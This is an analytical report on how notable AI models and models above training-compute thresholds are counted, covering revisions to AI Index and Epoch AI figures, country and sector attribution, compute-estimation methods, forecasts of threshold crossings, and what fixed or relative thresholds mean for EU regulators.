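The total for 2024 will probably rise too, so it needs a correction before anyone compares it with the total for 2025. The total for 2023 grew by 13% between its second and third counts. The same growth would raise the 2024 total from 98 to about 111. The estimated change from 2024 to 2025 would then range from almost none to an increase of 38%.

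This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the factors come from just two years. Adding 2022 would widen the range considerably. Its total had risen from 38 to 86 by the 2025 edition, a factor of 2.26, though over a longer period.

The two factors also don't measure quite the same thing. The 2023 factor compares a chart by sector with a chart by type of release, more than 14 months apart. The 2024 factor compares two charts of the same kind, 11 months apart. Its first count also came longer after the end of the year, when Epoch AI had had more time to find models. Both differences in timing should have made the 2024 revision smaller, but it was much larger.

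Something other than the passage of time must therefore have affected the count. Epoch AI may have searched harder in 2025, when it extended its documentation from notable models to everything in the database. If that led to a one-time burst of additions, the factor of 1.61 is too high for 2025. The tougher notability criteria should also make the revision smaller, because fewer models from 2025 will qualify later through citations.

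## How are models assigned to countries and sectors, and which are missed?

Officials and journalists usually quote a country's total of notable models, such as 59 American models for 2025, or a sector's share, such as industry's 90%, rather than the worldwide total. Compilers must assign each model to a country or sector before they can calculate these figures. Missing models also affect these figures more than the worldwide total. Adding three models barely changes a worldwide total of about 100, but it can raise a small country's count by more than half.

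### Crediting a model to a country

The AI Index gives a country full credit for a model if at least one author is affiliated with an institution there, regardless of who paid for the training or where the chips were.

The Stanford AI Index warns readers about the resulting double-counting. Its chart of ten countries shows 109 credits for 2023, but this understates the overlap because the chart leaves some countries out. The same chapter gives the EU 21 models. France and Germany account for only 13 of these, so other EU members must have had at least eight. Adding these eight makes at least 117 credits for 89 models, or about 1.3 per model.

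Suppose a paper has ten authors. Six work for a company in the US, three for a university in Canada and one for a company in France. The table shows how three rules would credit the paper's model. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) describes the second rule, and the third is hypothetical.

| Rule | US | Canada | France | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
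| At least one author (AI Index) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Authors' primary organisation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of authors | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

The AI Index's rule works reasonably well for counting the models a country had a part in, but poorly for dividing the world's output among countries. American institutions were involved in 61 of the 89 models (69%) but had at most 52% of the credits.

Epoch AI's 30% rule for industry-academia collaborations is stricter. The model in the example just qualifies, with seven authors from companies and three from a university. If one of the Canadians had worked for the American company instead, the university's share would have fallen below 30%, but Canada would still have received full credit for the model.

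Epoch AI still publishes the 30% rule, but it now fills in the sector automatically from the organisations listed for each model. That list doesn't include the number of authors from each organisation, so staff may no longer apply the rule. If they don't, a single university co-author might be enough for a company's model to be classified as a collaboration. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* repeats the 30% definition, but its categories are combinations of the organisation types that Epoch AI lists. It groups combinations with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other".

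International companies are harder to assign to a country. For notable models, the AI Index refers to institutions "based" in a country, but for foundation models its 2024 edition refers to institutions "headquartered" there. If researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing trained a model, it would seem to count as Chinese under the first wording and American under the second.

The AI Index may not apply its author rule literally. In the corrected figures for 2025, the UK has one notable model and Google has 14. Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so a literal application would probably give the UK more. The most likely explanation is that the figures rely on Epoch AI's country field, which describes the developing organisation, not individual authors. The field also allows the label "Multinational", which credits no particular country.

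### South Korea's count, from none to eight

The 2024 edition of the AI Index credited South Korea with no notable models for 2023. South Korea was also missing from the 14 countries in its foundation-model chart, an omission that Korean officials raised with the maintainers of Ecosystem Graphs. A year later, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) called the result "humiliating". According to the same article, Epoch AI had already recognised two of Naver's HyperCLOVA models as very large models in 2024.

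The 2025 edition listed one Korean model for 2024, LG AI Research's EXAONE 3.5. That put South Korea in fourth place, level with Canada, Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The government is not known to have requested the next additions. In July 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* reported that Epoch AI had marked three more LG models as notable. They were EXAONE 4.0, the reasoning model EXAONE Deep, and EXAONE Path 2.0, which analyses images of diseased tissue.

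South Korea ranked third, behind the US and China, with five models in the first version of the 2026 edition. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took this as evidence that national support was "already producing results" (The Korea Times, *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models*, 2026). But three of the five models were already on Epoch AI's list in July, and four came from one company.

On 23 April, after asking Stanford to check again, the ministry announced that the list would include these eight:

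| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0 (32B), EXAONE Path 2.0, EXAONE Deep (32B) |
| Upstage | Solar Open 100B |
| SK Telecom | A.X K1 |
| NC AI | VAETKI |
| Naver Cloud | HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B |

Model names are hard to match across languages. The Korean blogger naakjii spells NC AI's model "VAETKI", while The Asia Business Daily spells it "BAEKI" and DigitalToday (2026) calls it "VARCO". Someone searching in English could easily mistake these for three models or miss the one they want.

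Stanford HAI's corrected report gives South Korea eight models, but the old count of five has continued to circulate. *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* (권, 2026), an analysis of the AI Index for a Korean research institute, still gave the old count at the end of May.

#### Real omissions, or a reward for asking?

The ministry's view that the AI Index had missed models is plausible. SK Telecom (2025) unveiled A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on 28 December 2025, 46 days before the copy that Stanford HAI first used. A Korean release that recent could well have been missing, given the delays that Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page describes for less prominent models.

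Separate evidence also suggests that Korean developers are competitive. In August 2026, *AAII* (Kim, 2026) reported that South Korea was a "solid third" on an index of model performance, and that the start-ups Motif and Upstage had the best results outside the US and China. These results concern later models, but they make a count of eight notable Korean models for 2025 more believable than a count of zero for 2023.

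A country's count may depend partly on whether anyone lobbies for it. The corrected figures still included only one model each for the UK, France, Canada and Hong Kong. Nobody knows how many models a ministry in any of those places would have found if it had checked as carefully.

South Korea has continued to check Epoch AI's list of notable models. On 11 August 2026, the ministry announced that all four teams then in the government's programme to build domestic models had new models on the list. The law firm Shin & Kim discusses the announcement in *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) and adds that only the US, China and South Korea had notable models from 2026 at that point. Epoch AI may not yet have recorded or assessed some European or Canadian models, which is at least as likely as no developer there having released a notable model in seven months.

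These explanations are compatible. The three additions may all meet Epoch AI's criteria, and there is no sign that staff applied them less strictly. The bias would come from the search, because the ministry's request brought Korean models to the compilers' attention and nobody did the same for similar models elsewhere. Outsiders can look up Epoch AI's stated grounds for adding the Korean models, but they can't check models that nobody suggested.

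A country's count is also a poor measure of technological independence, which is the aim of the Korean programme. In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud from the programme for failing a "sovereignty" requirement. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) reports that the problem was the weights of an encoder, which converts inputs into a form the rest of the model can use. The AI Index has no such requirement, so it still counts Naver Cloud's model as Korean. A Korean company that fine-tuned an American model could also add one to South Korea's total without adding to America's.

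### The US and China on different lists

China's share of the world's models ranges from about an eighth to two fifths, depending on the list and the year.

| Count | US | China | China's share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation models, 2023 | 109 | 20 | 13% |
| Notable models, 2023 | 61 | 15 | 17% |
| Notable models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 25% |
| Notable models, 2025, first version | 50 | 30 | 32% |
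| Notable models, 2025, corrected | 59 | 35 | 34% |
| Epoch AI's wider database, January 2025 | Not given | 485 of 2,233 | 22% |
| CAICT's large models, July 2025 | Not given | 1,509 of 3,755 | 40% |

In 2023, the US had more than five times as many foundation models as China and about four times as many notable models. CAICT's list must have included fewer US models than Chinese ones, because Xinhua reports that China's total was the highest in the world.

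Part of the difference comes from the lists' inclusion criteria. CAICT counts large models without defining the term, and a model does not have to be world-leading to be included. Notability usually requires record performance, a large budget, or many users or citations. If China has many competent models and fewer outstanding ones, its share will be higher on the broader list. The cost criterion probably also favours the US, because Stanford HAI finds that American models use more training compute than Chinese ones, though it cautions that American developers have not directly reported their compute in recent years.

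Ecosystem Graphs had more models for 2023 than the notable list did, but China's share of them was smaller, so breadth can't be the whole explanation. The language of the sources probably matters more here. The English-language press coverage that missed Korean models may have missed Chinese ones too, which would fit the AI Index's warning about gaps in the list.

Epoch AI's staff also find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites, according to its study of Chinese training compute. They made "a focused effort" to improve coverage of China but thought it might still be worse than for other countries. They expected few gaps among the largest models, which were the subject of the study. The study used the wider database because Chinese models had been "less likely to be notable historically".

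CAICT, a Chinese institute, could have the opposite bias. It presumably finds domestic models more easily than foreign ones, so its worldwide total may leave out many foreign models. China's true share would then be below 40%.

Citation habits seem to matter less than one might expect. According to Stanford HAI, China produced 22.6% of all citations to AI publications in 2023 and the US 13.0%. Very highly cited papers are a better comparison, because a model needs thousands of citations to qualify as notable. American institutions contributed to 50 of that year's 100 most-cited AI papers and Chinese ones to 34, a ratio of about 1.5 to one. On the notable list for the same year, American models outnumbered Chinese ones four to one.

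The citation data cover only papers in English, so they may understate China's position. Developers who announce a model without a paper in English are also at a disadvantage. But Stanford HAI took its first count for 2023 on January 1, 2024, when hardly any 2023 papers could have had enough citations, so citations can't account for much of the American lead on the notable list for 2023.

#### Has China caught up?

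On the notable list alone, the ratio of American to Chinese models fell from 4.1 in 2023 to 2.7 in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. Each ratio uses the first count for that year, so models from each year had roughly the same amount of time to be added to the list. The correction to the 2025 count barely changed that year's ratio.

Some of this is probably real. Stanford HAI also reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% in performance in March 2026. But better coverage of China would produce the same trend. Suppose that the US releases 60 notable models every year and China 30, and that compilers always find 90% of the American ones. If they find half of the Chinese models in the first year and 80% in the second, the ratio falls by more than a third without any change in the number of releases:

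First year: 54 / 15 = 3.6

Second year: 54 / 24 = 2.25

The AI Index's 2024 and 2025 editions acknowledge that some models may be missing but maintain that the data can reveal "trends in relative terms". That holds only if the compilers miss about the same share of models in every country and year. The 2026 edition is more careful, describing the list as "not a census" and recommending that readers treat the trends as patterns within the dataset.

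### Did industry's share really jump from 60% to 90%?

The 2025 edition reported that companies produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, compared with 60% in 2023. Of the 61 models it counted, 55 came from industry, five from collaborations with universities, one from a company and a government body, and none from universities alone.

Academic models are at a disadvantage in such a comparison because they rarely have a million users or cost a million dollars to train. They must usually qualify through a record result or through citations, which build up slowly. Stanford HAI acknowledges in a footnote that a count of zero means only that Epoch AI had not identified any academic models as notable.

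However, citations are probably not the main reason for the change, because they should have caused a similar shortage of academic models in the first counts for earlier years, and the first count for 2023 doesn't show one.

| Year | Total | Industry | Joint with academia | Academia | Industry's share | Share with any company involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 32 | 1 | 3 | 84% | 87% |
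| 2023 | 89 | 51 | 21 | 15 | 57% | 81% |
| 2024 | 61 | 55 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 2025 | 95 | 87 | 5 | 1 | 92% | 97% |

Epoch AI had marked 15 academic models from 2023 as notable by the first day of 2024. These models had even less time to collect citations than the 2024 models did before their first count, so most must have qualified another way, probably by setting a record.

A generous allowance for slow citations would be to assume that the first count for 2024 missed as many academic models as the count for 2023 had found:

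55 / (61 + 15) = 72%

On this assumption, industry's share would have risen by 15 percentage points instead of 33, so slow recognition could explain at most about half of the rise. It probably explains much less, and the later additions for 2023 support this. If the 60% in the 2025 edition comes from the copy taken in March 2025, industry's share of 2023 models had risen slightly since the first count, whereas a wave of newly recognised academic papers would have lowered it.

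Another possible explanation is the cost criterion, which Epoch AI seems to have introduced between the two counts. It would have added company models without removing any academic ones. Even if 30 of the 55 industry models for 2024 had qualified on cost alone, excluding them would only reduce industry's share to 25 of 31, or 81%.

The fall in joint models, from 21 to five, accounts for about 15 points of the 33-point rise and may partly reflect how companies announce their work. A paper lists university co-authors, but a blog post about a new product often lists no authors. If companies publish fewer papers, some collaborations will look like the work of one company. One sign that companies are publishing fewer papers is that industry alone produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only seven in 2023.

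Models missing from the 2024 data could change this result. The total for that year later rose from 61 to 98. If all 37 additional models had come from universities or collaborations, industry's share would have dropped to 56%, erasing the whole rise. That is very unlikely, because Epoch AI has also added many company models for past years. Readers can look up the revised split in the data Stanford HAI publishes with its charts.

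The best evidence for a real shift away from academia comes from 2025. The first count for that year included only one academic model, and the corrected count has two out of 102. A shorter list can't explain this, because the first count was slightly larger than the one for 2023. High training costs are a plausible reason. The AI Index's 2024 edition estimated that compute cost $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, far more than universities can spend on one model.

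But measuring from 2023 makes the change look more sudden than it was. In the first counts, industry's share was already 84% for 2022, and it was 92% for 2025. The 2022 count was small, and Epoch AI later more than doubled it, so the 84% is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that academic and joint models had an unusually large share of the list in 2023.

Universities still do influential research. They produced 85% of AI publications in 2023 and, without company co-authors, 42 of the 100 most cited. Many of those papers concern methods, data or evaluation and don't introduce a model that Epoch AI would list. Industry therefore accounts for 90% of notable trained models but a far smaller share of AI research as a whole.

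## How many models pass a training-compute threshold?

Counting models above a training-compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, seems to avoid most of the judgements needed to count notable models. Compilers don't have to wait for citations or decide whether a benchmark matters, and a model that qualifies on release will still qualify ten years later.

A developer can know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, explains that EU regulators expect developers to estimate a model's compute before a large training run. Developers may have to notify the European Commission before the run has finished.

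Everyone else must rely on what the developer discloses. Some laws also add conditions unrelated to compute. According to Steptoe, the EU treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose only if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A protein-folding model trained with the same amount of compute would be included in a count based only on compute, but not in one based on the EU's definition.

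### Estimating compute from outside

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it prefers to count the arithmetic. Epoch AI gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of data:

compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. The 3 is there because adjusting the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing an output, and training does both. For a language model that sees its data once, this comes to the same 6 × parameters × tokens as in the Llama 2 estimate. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens:

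6 × (200 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under 10^25. With 9 trillion tokens, it would be 1.08 × 10^25, just over. Epoch AI notes that some developers disclose only that they used "trillions" of data points, which would be too vague to show which side of the threshold this model falls on.

The alternative, which for Llama 2 relied on Meta's chip-hours, starts from the hardware:

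compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is often the least certain part. Epoch AI assumes 20–60% in its forecasts, based on past training runs, and puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. For a hypothetical run on 4,000 of these chips for 100 days, that gives:

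At 20% utilisation: 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

At 60% utilisation: 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

So even someone who knew exactly how many chips the company used, and for how long, couldn't tell whether this model had passed 10^25. Using 8-bit numbers would double the chips' peak speed and widen the range further.

If the developer also keeps the hardware secret, researchers may have to estimate compute from a statement about training cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

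#### Working backwards from test scores

For some language models, Epoch AI has only benchmark scores, so it estimates training compute from those. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

Epoch AI checked the method by applying it to models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table shows four of the seven results.

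| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 |

Two of the seven estimates, for the smaller Llama and for Qwen2.5, were on the wrong side of 10^25. Both were too high.

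The method also becomes less accurate over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a newer model's scores make its training run look larger than it was. Epoch AI therefore didn't use scores to estimate compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also didn't use them for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, because these do extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without any extra training. It still put Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3 on its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, without compute figures, based on their performance and how many chips their developers had.

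### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI labels each record in its database by how reliable it is. "Confident" means the developer or another good source reported all the inputs. "Likely" means staff had to assume something, such as the size of the dataset, but knew most of the rest. "Speculative" means the estimate rests on several assumptions that could be wrong. Epoch AI gives an error band for each label. The third column applies those bands to a model with an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the last column shows how high an estimate must be for its whole band to lie above 10^25.

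| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Possible range for 2 × 10^25 (FLOP) | Estimate needed to be clear of 10^25 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | 30 | 6.7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 |

A model estimated at twice the threshold could therefore be on either side of it, even if the estimate has the best confidence label. This affects much of the list. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI lists above 10^25 FLOP, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 14 of those estimates are no higher than 3 × 10^25.

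Inflection-2.5 is a borderline case for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Its developer said that it used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the earlier Inflection-2 reportedly used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2.5 beat it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI therefore assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, and listed it at exactly the threshold.

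Other evidence can narrow the range around an estimate. Claude Opus 4 has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI compared it with Anthropic's smaller models and concluded that the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. That range is much narrower than a factor of 30, but the model could still be above or below 10^26.

Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25, though it can't rule out that they are above it. If all 22 were above, the total would be 55 instead of 33.

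Even when compute estimates are right on average, they can produce a count that is too high, because there are usually more models just below a high threshold than just above it. Suppose that 40 models are slightly below the threshold and 20 slightly above, and that a quarter of the estimates in each group fall on the wrong side. The count would wrongly include ten models and leave out five, for a total of 25 instead of 20.

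### Three totals from one dataset

How the threshold combines with other rules matters even more than the errors. In May 2025, Epoch AI gave three figures for models above 10^23 FLOP, all from its own data:

| Models above 10^23 FLOP | Number |
|---|---|
| Probably above the threshold | At least 324 |
| Of these, notable | 156 |
| Of these, notable and with a specific compute estimate | 84 |

The first figure is almost four times the last. About half the models drop out because nobody has marked them as notable. Another 72 are notable, and Epoch AI thought they had probably passed the threshold, but it had no number for their training compute.

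Someone who downloads the database and filters by compute will lose this last group without noticing. The same happens at higher thresholds. Eight of the 33 models above 10^25, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's Sora, have no compute figure, so a filter would return 25.

Counts for earlier years also disagree. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* gives 11 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2020, rising to 81 by 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* found only two for 2020 among the notable models with compute estimates. The increase from 81 to at least 324 by May 2025 is probably due partly to a wider search as well as to new releases.

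The gap between the number of all models and the number of notable ones should be much smaller near the frontier, where almost every model qualifies as notable on cost or performance. Forecasts based on notable models are therefore more reliable for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^23 FLOP.

### Two forecasts

Two groups used Epoch AI's notable models to forecast how many would pass various thresholds. They published about five weeks apart in spring 2025.

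Epoch AI first estimated the compute of the largest training run by projecting how much the developer would spend on hardware, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long the run would last. It then placed the other models below the largest one, using the spread of training compute seen between 2010 and 2024. Finally, it projected how many notable models with known compute would appear each year, drew that many at random from the spread and counted the distinct training runs above each threshold.

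Epoch AI ran this for three scenarios. The median one continues past trends, with the compute of the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
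| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI originally set the median hardware budget at about $300 billion and the aggressive one at about $2 trillion. It cut both after adding up the electricity that all the projected models would need in 2030 and finding the total unreasonable. Even after the cut, training in the aggressive scenario would need around 700 gigawatts, about seven times what Epoch AI expected all AI data centres to have by then. It called this "plausible but unlikely".

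Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, began with the total amount of computing available for AI and shared it out among models. They had two estimates of how fast that total was growing, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the lower one three times as much weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) / 4 ≈ 4.1

The simulation assigned 40% of total compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest went to experiments and to running finished models. The largest model took between 5% and 50% of the training compute. About 90% of the training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, about 9% to models in the next factor of ten down, and so on. Within each size band, the simulation added models until it had used up the band's compute.

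Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. The median projection for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 45 to 148.

### Why the forecasts differ

The two forecasts are easiest to compare at 10^26 FLOP. The table treats the start of a year as the end of the previous year.

| End of | Epoch AI, median scenario | Kumar and Manning, median and 90% range |
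|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10 | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | About 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 80 | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | Not given | 81 (45–148) |
| 2029 | Over 200 | Not given |

The two forecasts nearly agree for 2026, but Epoch AI's figure for 2027 is 70% higher. The main reason is probably how each forecast distributes models across levels of training compute below the frontier.

Kumar and Manning's forecast groups models by training compute, with each group spanning a factor of ten. Each group gets about a tenth of the total compute of the group above it, but each of its models also uses about a tenth as much, so every group has about the same number of models, roughly 15 a year. In Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030, only 11 of 162 models are within a factor of ten of the largest, and most are much smaller. This difference has little effect on the number of models above 10^26 while that threshold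 is near the frontier. Once the frontier is well past the threshold, the many smaller models start to cross it too, and Epoch AI's count rises increasingly above Kumar and Manning's.

Growth rates add to the difference. Epoch AI assumes the largest run grows 4.6-fold every year until 2030. Kumar and Manning's total grows more slowly and they cut the share for training from 40% to 30%, so the compute available for training only about triples in 2027. That share is uncertain. They took the 40% from one published analysis, but the share was 90% for 2024 in a different Epoch AI model.

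The ranges also mean different things. Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 for the start of 2027 covers three scenarios that Epoch chose as plausible extremes, without giving their probabilities. Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 is a 90% interval, but it covers only uncertainty about their model's settings, not AI models missing from the database.

#### Tests on past data

Both groups tested their methods on years that had already passed. Epoch AI fitted a simplified version of its method to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, they were off by 8.5. An error of five models matters more for a threshold that only a few models pass each year than for one that dozens pass.

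Kumar and Manning compared their model's predictions with the actual totals for 2020–2023 at three thresholds. All 12 totals were inside the 90% ranges, but this is limited evidence of the model's accuracy because they had fitted it to data from 2017–2023, which includes the years tested. In four of the 12 cases, both the prediction and the actual total were zero, and some of the ranges were wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual total was 54.

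Their figure for the end of 2024 is a slightly better test, because the only data from that year they used in the fit was the size of the largest model. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Nobody seems to have published a complete count for late 2026. Epoch AI's page on models above 10^25 FLOP still lists 33, but the newest of them date from about the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's forecasts were close at that point, since the midpoint between their medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34. This was an easy test, though, because Epoch AI had already found 30 when Kumar and Manning published that April.

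At least three later models belong on the list. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, which it still called the largest known training run in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, has since passed it with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26. Adding these three gives a minimum for each threshold:

| Threshold | Models identified | Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | Epoch AI, start of 2027 |
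|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | At least 36 | 77 (51–119) | Not given |
| 10^26 FLOP | At least 4 | 24 (12–38) | About 30 (10–80) |

The four models above 10^26 are Grok 3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Opus 4 is uncertain.

Both minimums are below the forecasters' lowest figures, but this is weak evidence that the forecasts have failed. The list has no Google or Anthropic models from after mid-2025. It omits Claude Fable 5.2, for example, which has the highest score on Epoch AI's own capabilities index and very probably passed 10^25. The count would reach Kumar and Manning's median for 10^26 if 20 more models had passed that threshold and Epoch AI hadn't listed them or couldn't estimate their compute. Five large companies with four such training runs each since mid-2025 would be enough. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it while the companies keep their compute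 secret.

The size of the largest run is easier to check than the number of models. Kumar and Manning took GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2024. GPT-6 Astra appeared 28 months later with about 25 times as much compute, so the largest run grew roughly fourfold a year, a little slower than in Epoch AI's median scenario. If a company has trained something larger without disclosing enough for an estimate, the true growth rate is higher.

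Slower growth at the frontier would somewhat reduce the number of models above 10^26, but probably not to four. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist who covers EU regulation, wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 in the coming months.

### What a fixed threshold means for regulators

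If training compute keeps growing, more new models will exceed a fixed threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP, each year. Kumar and Manning's median projections imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

The European Commission's AI Office has to examine the models that pass the threshold. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of the office's staff were working on AI safety shortly before its enforcement powers took effect. They do some of their work per company rather than per model, so their workload need not grow quite as fast as the number of models.

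The forecast also doesn't match the law exactly. Kumar and Manning point out that it includes models available only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and that regulation might discourage developers from releasing large models. However, it leaves out versions of models modified by other companies, a few of which could count as new models under the Commission's one-third guideline.

Fixed thresholds also become less reliable at catching capable models over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Raising the threshold would make this problem worse. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of this effect range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. After three years, matching a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP would take 1.7 × 10^24 on the slower estimate and 6.7 × 10^22 on the faster one. A new model as capable as one that was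 worrying enough to regulate in 2023 could therefore fall well below the threshold. The threshold should fall if the aim is to catch every model above some level of capability, but rise if the aim is to keep the list short and watch only the leaders.

The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's in-house research service, the JRC (2025), published a set of six expert reports, one of them on compute thresholds.

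#### The missing official list

An official list of models above 10^25 FLOP would settle many of these uncertainties, because developers know their own compute. Article 52 requires the European Commission to publish its list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to have published the list or the number of notifications it had received.

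The AI Office presumably has a working list. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but enforcement started only in August 2026, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Three weeks later the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions sent to providers of models with systemic risk, so the office must have had some idea of who those providers were.

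When the official list appears, it may be shorter than Epoch AI's because nearly all of the 33 models Epoch AI identified are old enough to have until August 2027 to comply. Successful objections from developers and the Commission's own designations would also make the two lists differ, so the number of models on the official list wouldn't show how many had passed the threshold.

#### Tying the threshold to the largest model

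A regulator could use a relative threshold instead of a fixed one, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning suggest that the regulator could look up the largest existing model every three months and apply extra requirements to any model trained in the next three months that meets the threshold.

Their median forecast for such a rule is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no trend. A regulator could adjust the workload by changing the distance. Covering models within a factor of about three would catch six to eight a year, and widening that to a factor of about 30 would catch 20 to 24.

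The real numbers will probably vary more from year to year than these medians do. The 90% range for a factor of ten runs from six or seven models to as many as 35, depending on the year. Among notable models with known compute, the actual number was seven in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from three to 56.

A moving threshold would also exempt models from regulation without their becoming any safer. With GPT-6 Astra as the largest model, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-5 would fall below it. One company's unusually large training run could exempt several of its competitors. The rule would depend on a single estimate, so if GPT-6 Astra had used three times as much compute, the threshold would be three times as high. Regulators would need the largest developer to report its figure,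 whereas under a fixed threshold each company only has to know its own.

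## What do release counts show about the pace of AI development?

Forecasts of how many models will cross a compute threshold depend on how fast the number of releases is growing. That rate is much less certain than the growth rate of training compute, though both are estimated from the same database. Neither rate measures how quickly models are improving.

### How fast is the number of releases growing?

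Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models for 2023, 44 of which had a compute estimate. Since 2010, the total had grown by 12% a year and the number with an estimate by 18%. At those rates, the total doubles about every six years and the number with an estimate about every four.

Models with a compute estimate are a subset of notable models, so their number can't grow faster than the total indefinitely. The two rates imply that the share of notable models with an estimate roughly doubled between 2010 and 2023, so part of the 18% growth comes from better disclosure and estimation. If both rates continued, models with an estimate would outnumber all notable base models by about 2032. Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 already has 162 models with an estimate, while growth of 12% a year gives only 155 notable base models. Elsewhere in the same report, Epoch AI gives 140 for the 18% path, which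 matches 18% annual growth from 44 models.

Growth may not be exponential. An exponential curve rises by a fixed percentage each year, while a straight line rises by a fixed number of models. Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that increases with poor fit and with each adjustable number in the curve, so lower is better.

| Years fitted | Exponential | Straight line |
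|---|---|---|
| 2010–2024 | 71 | 59 |
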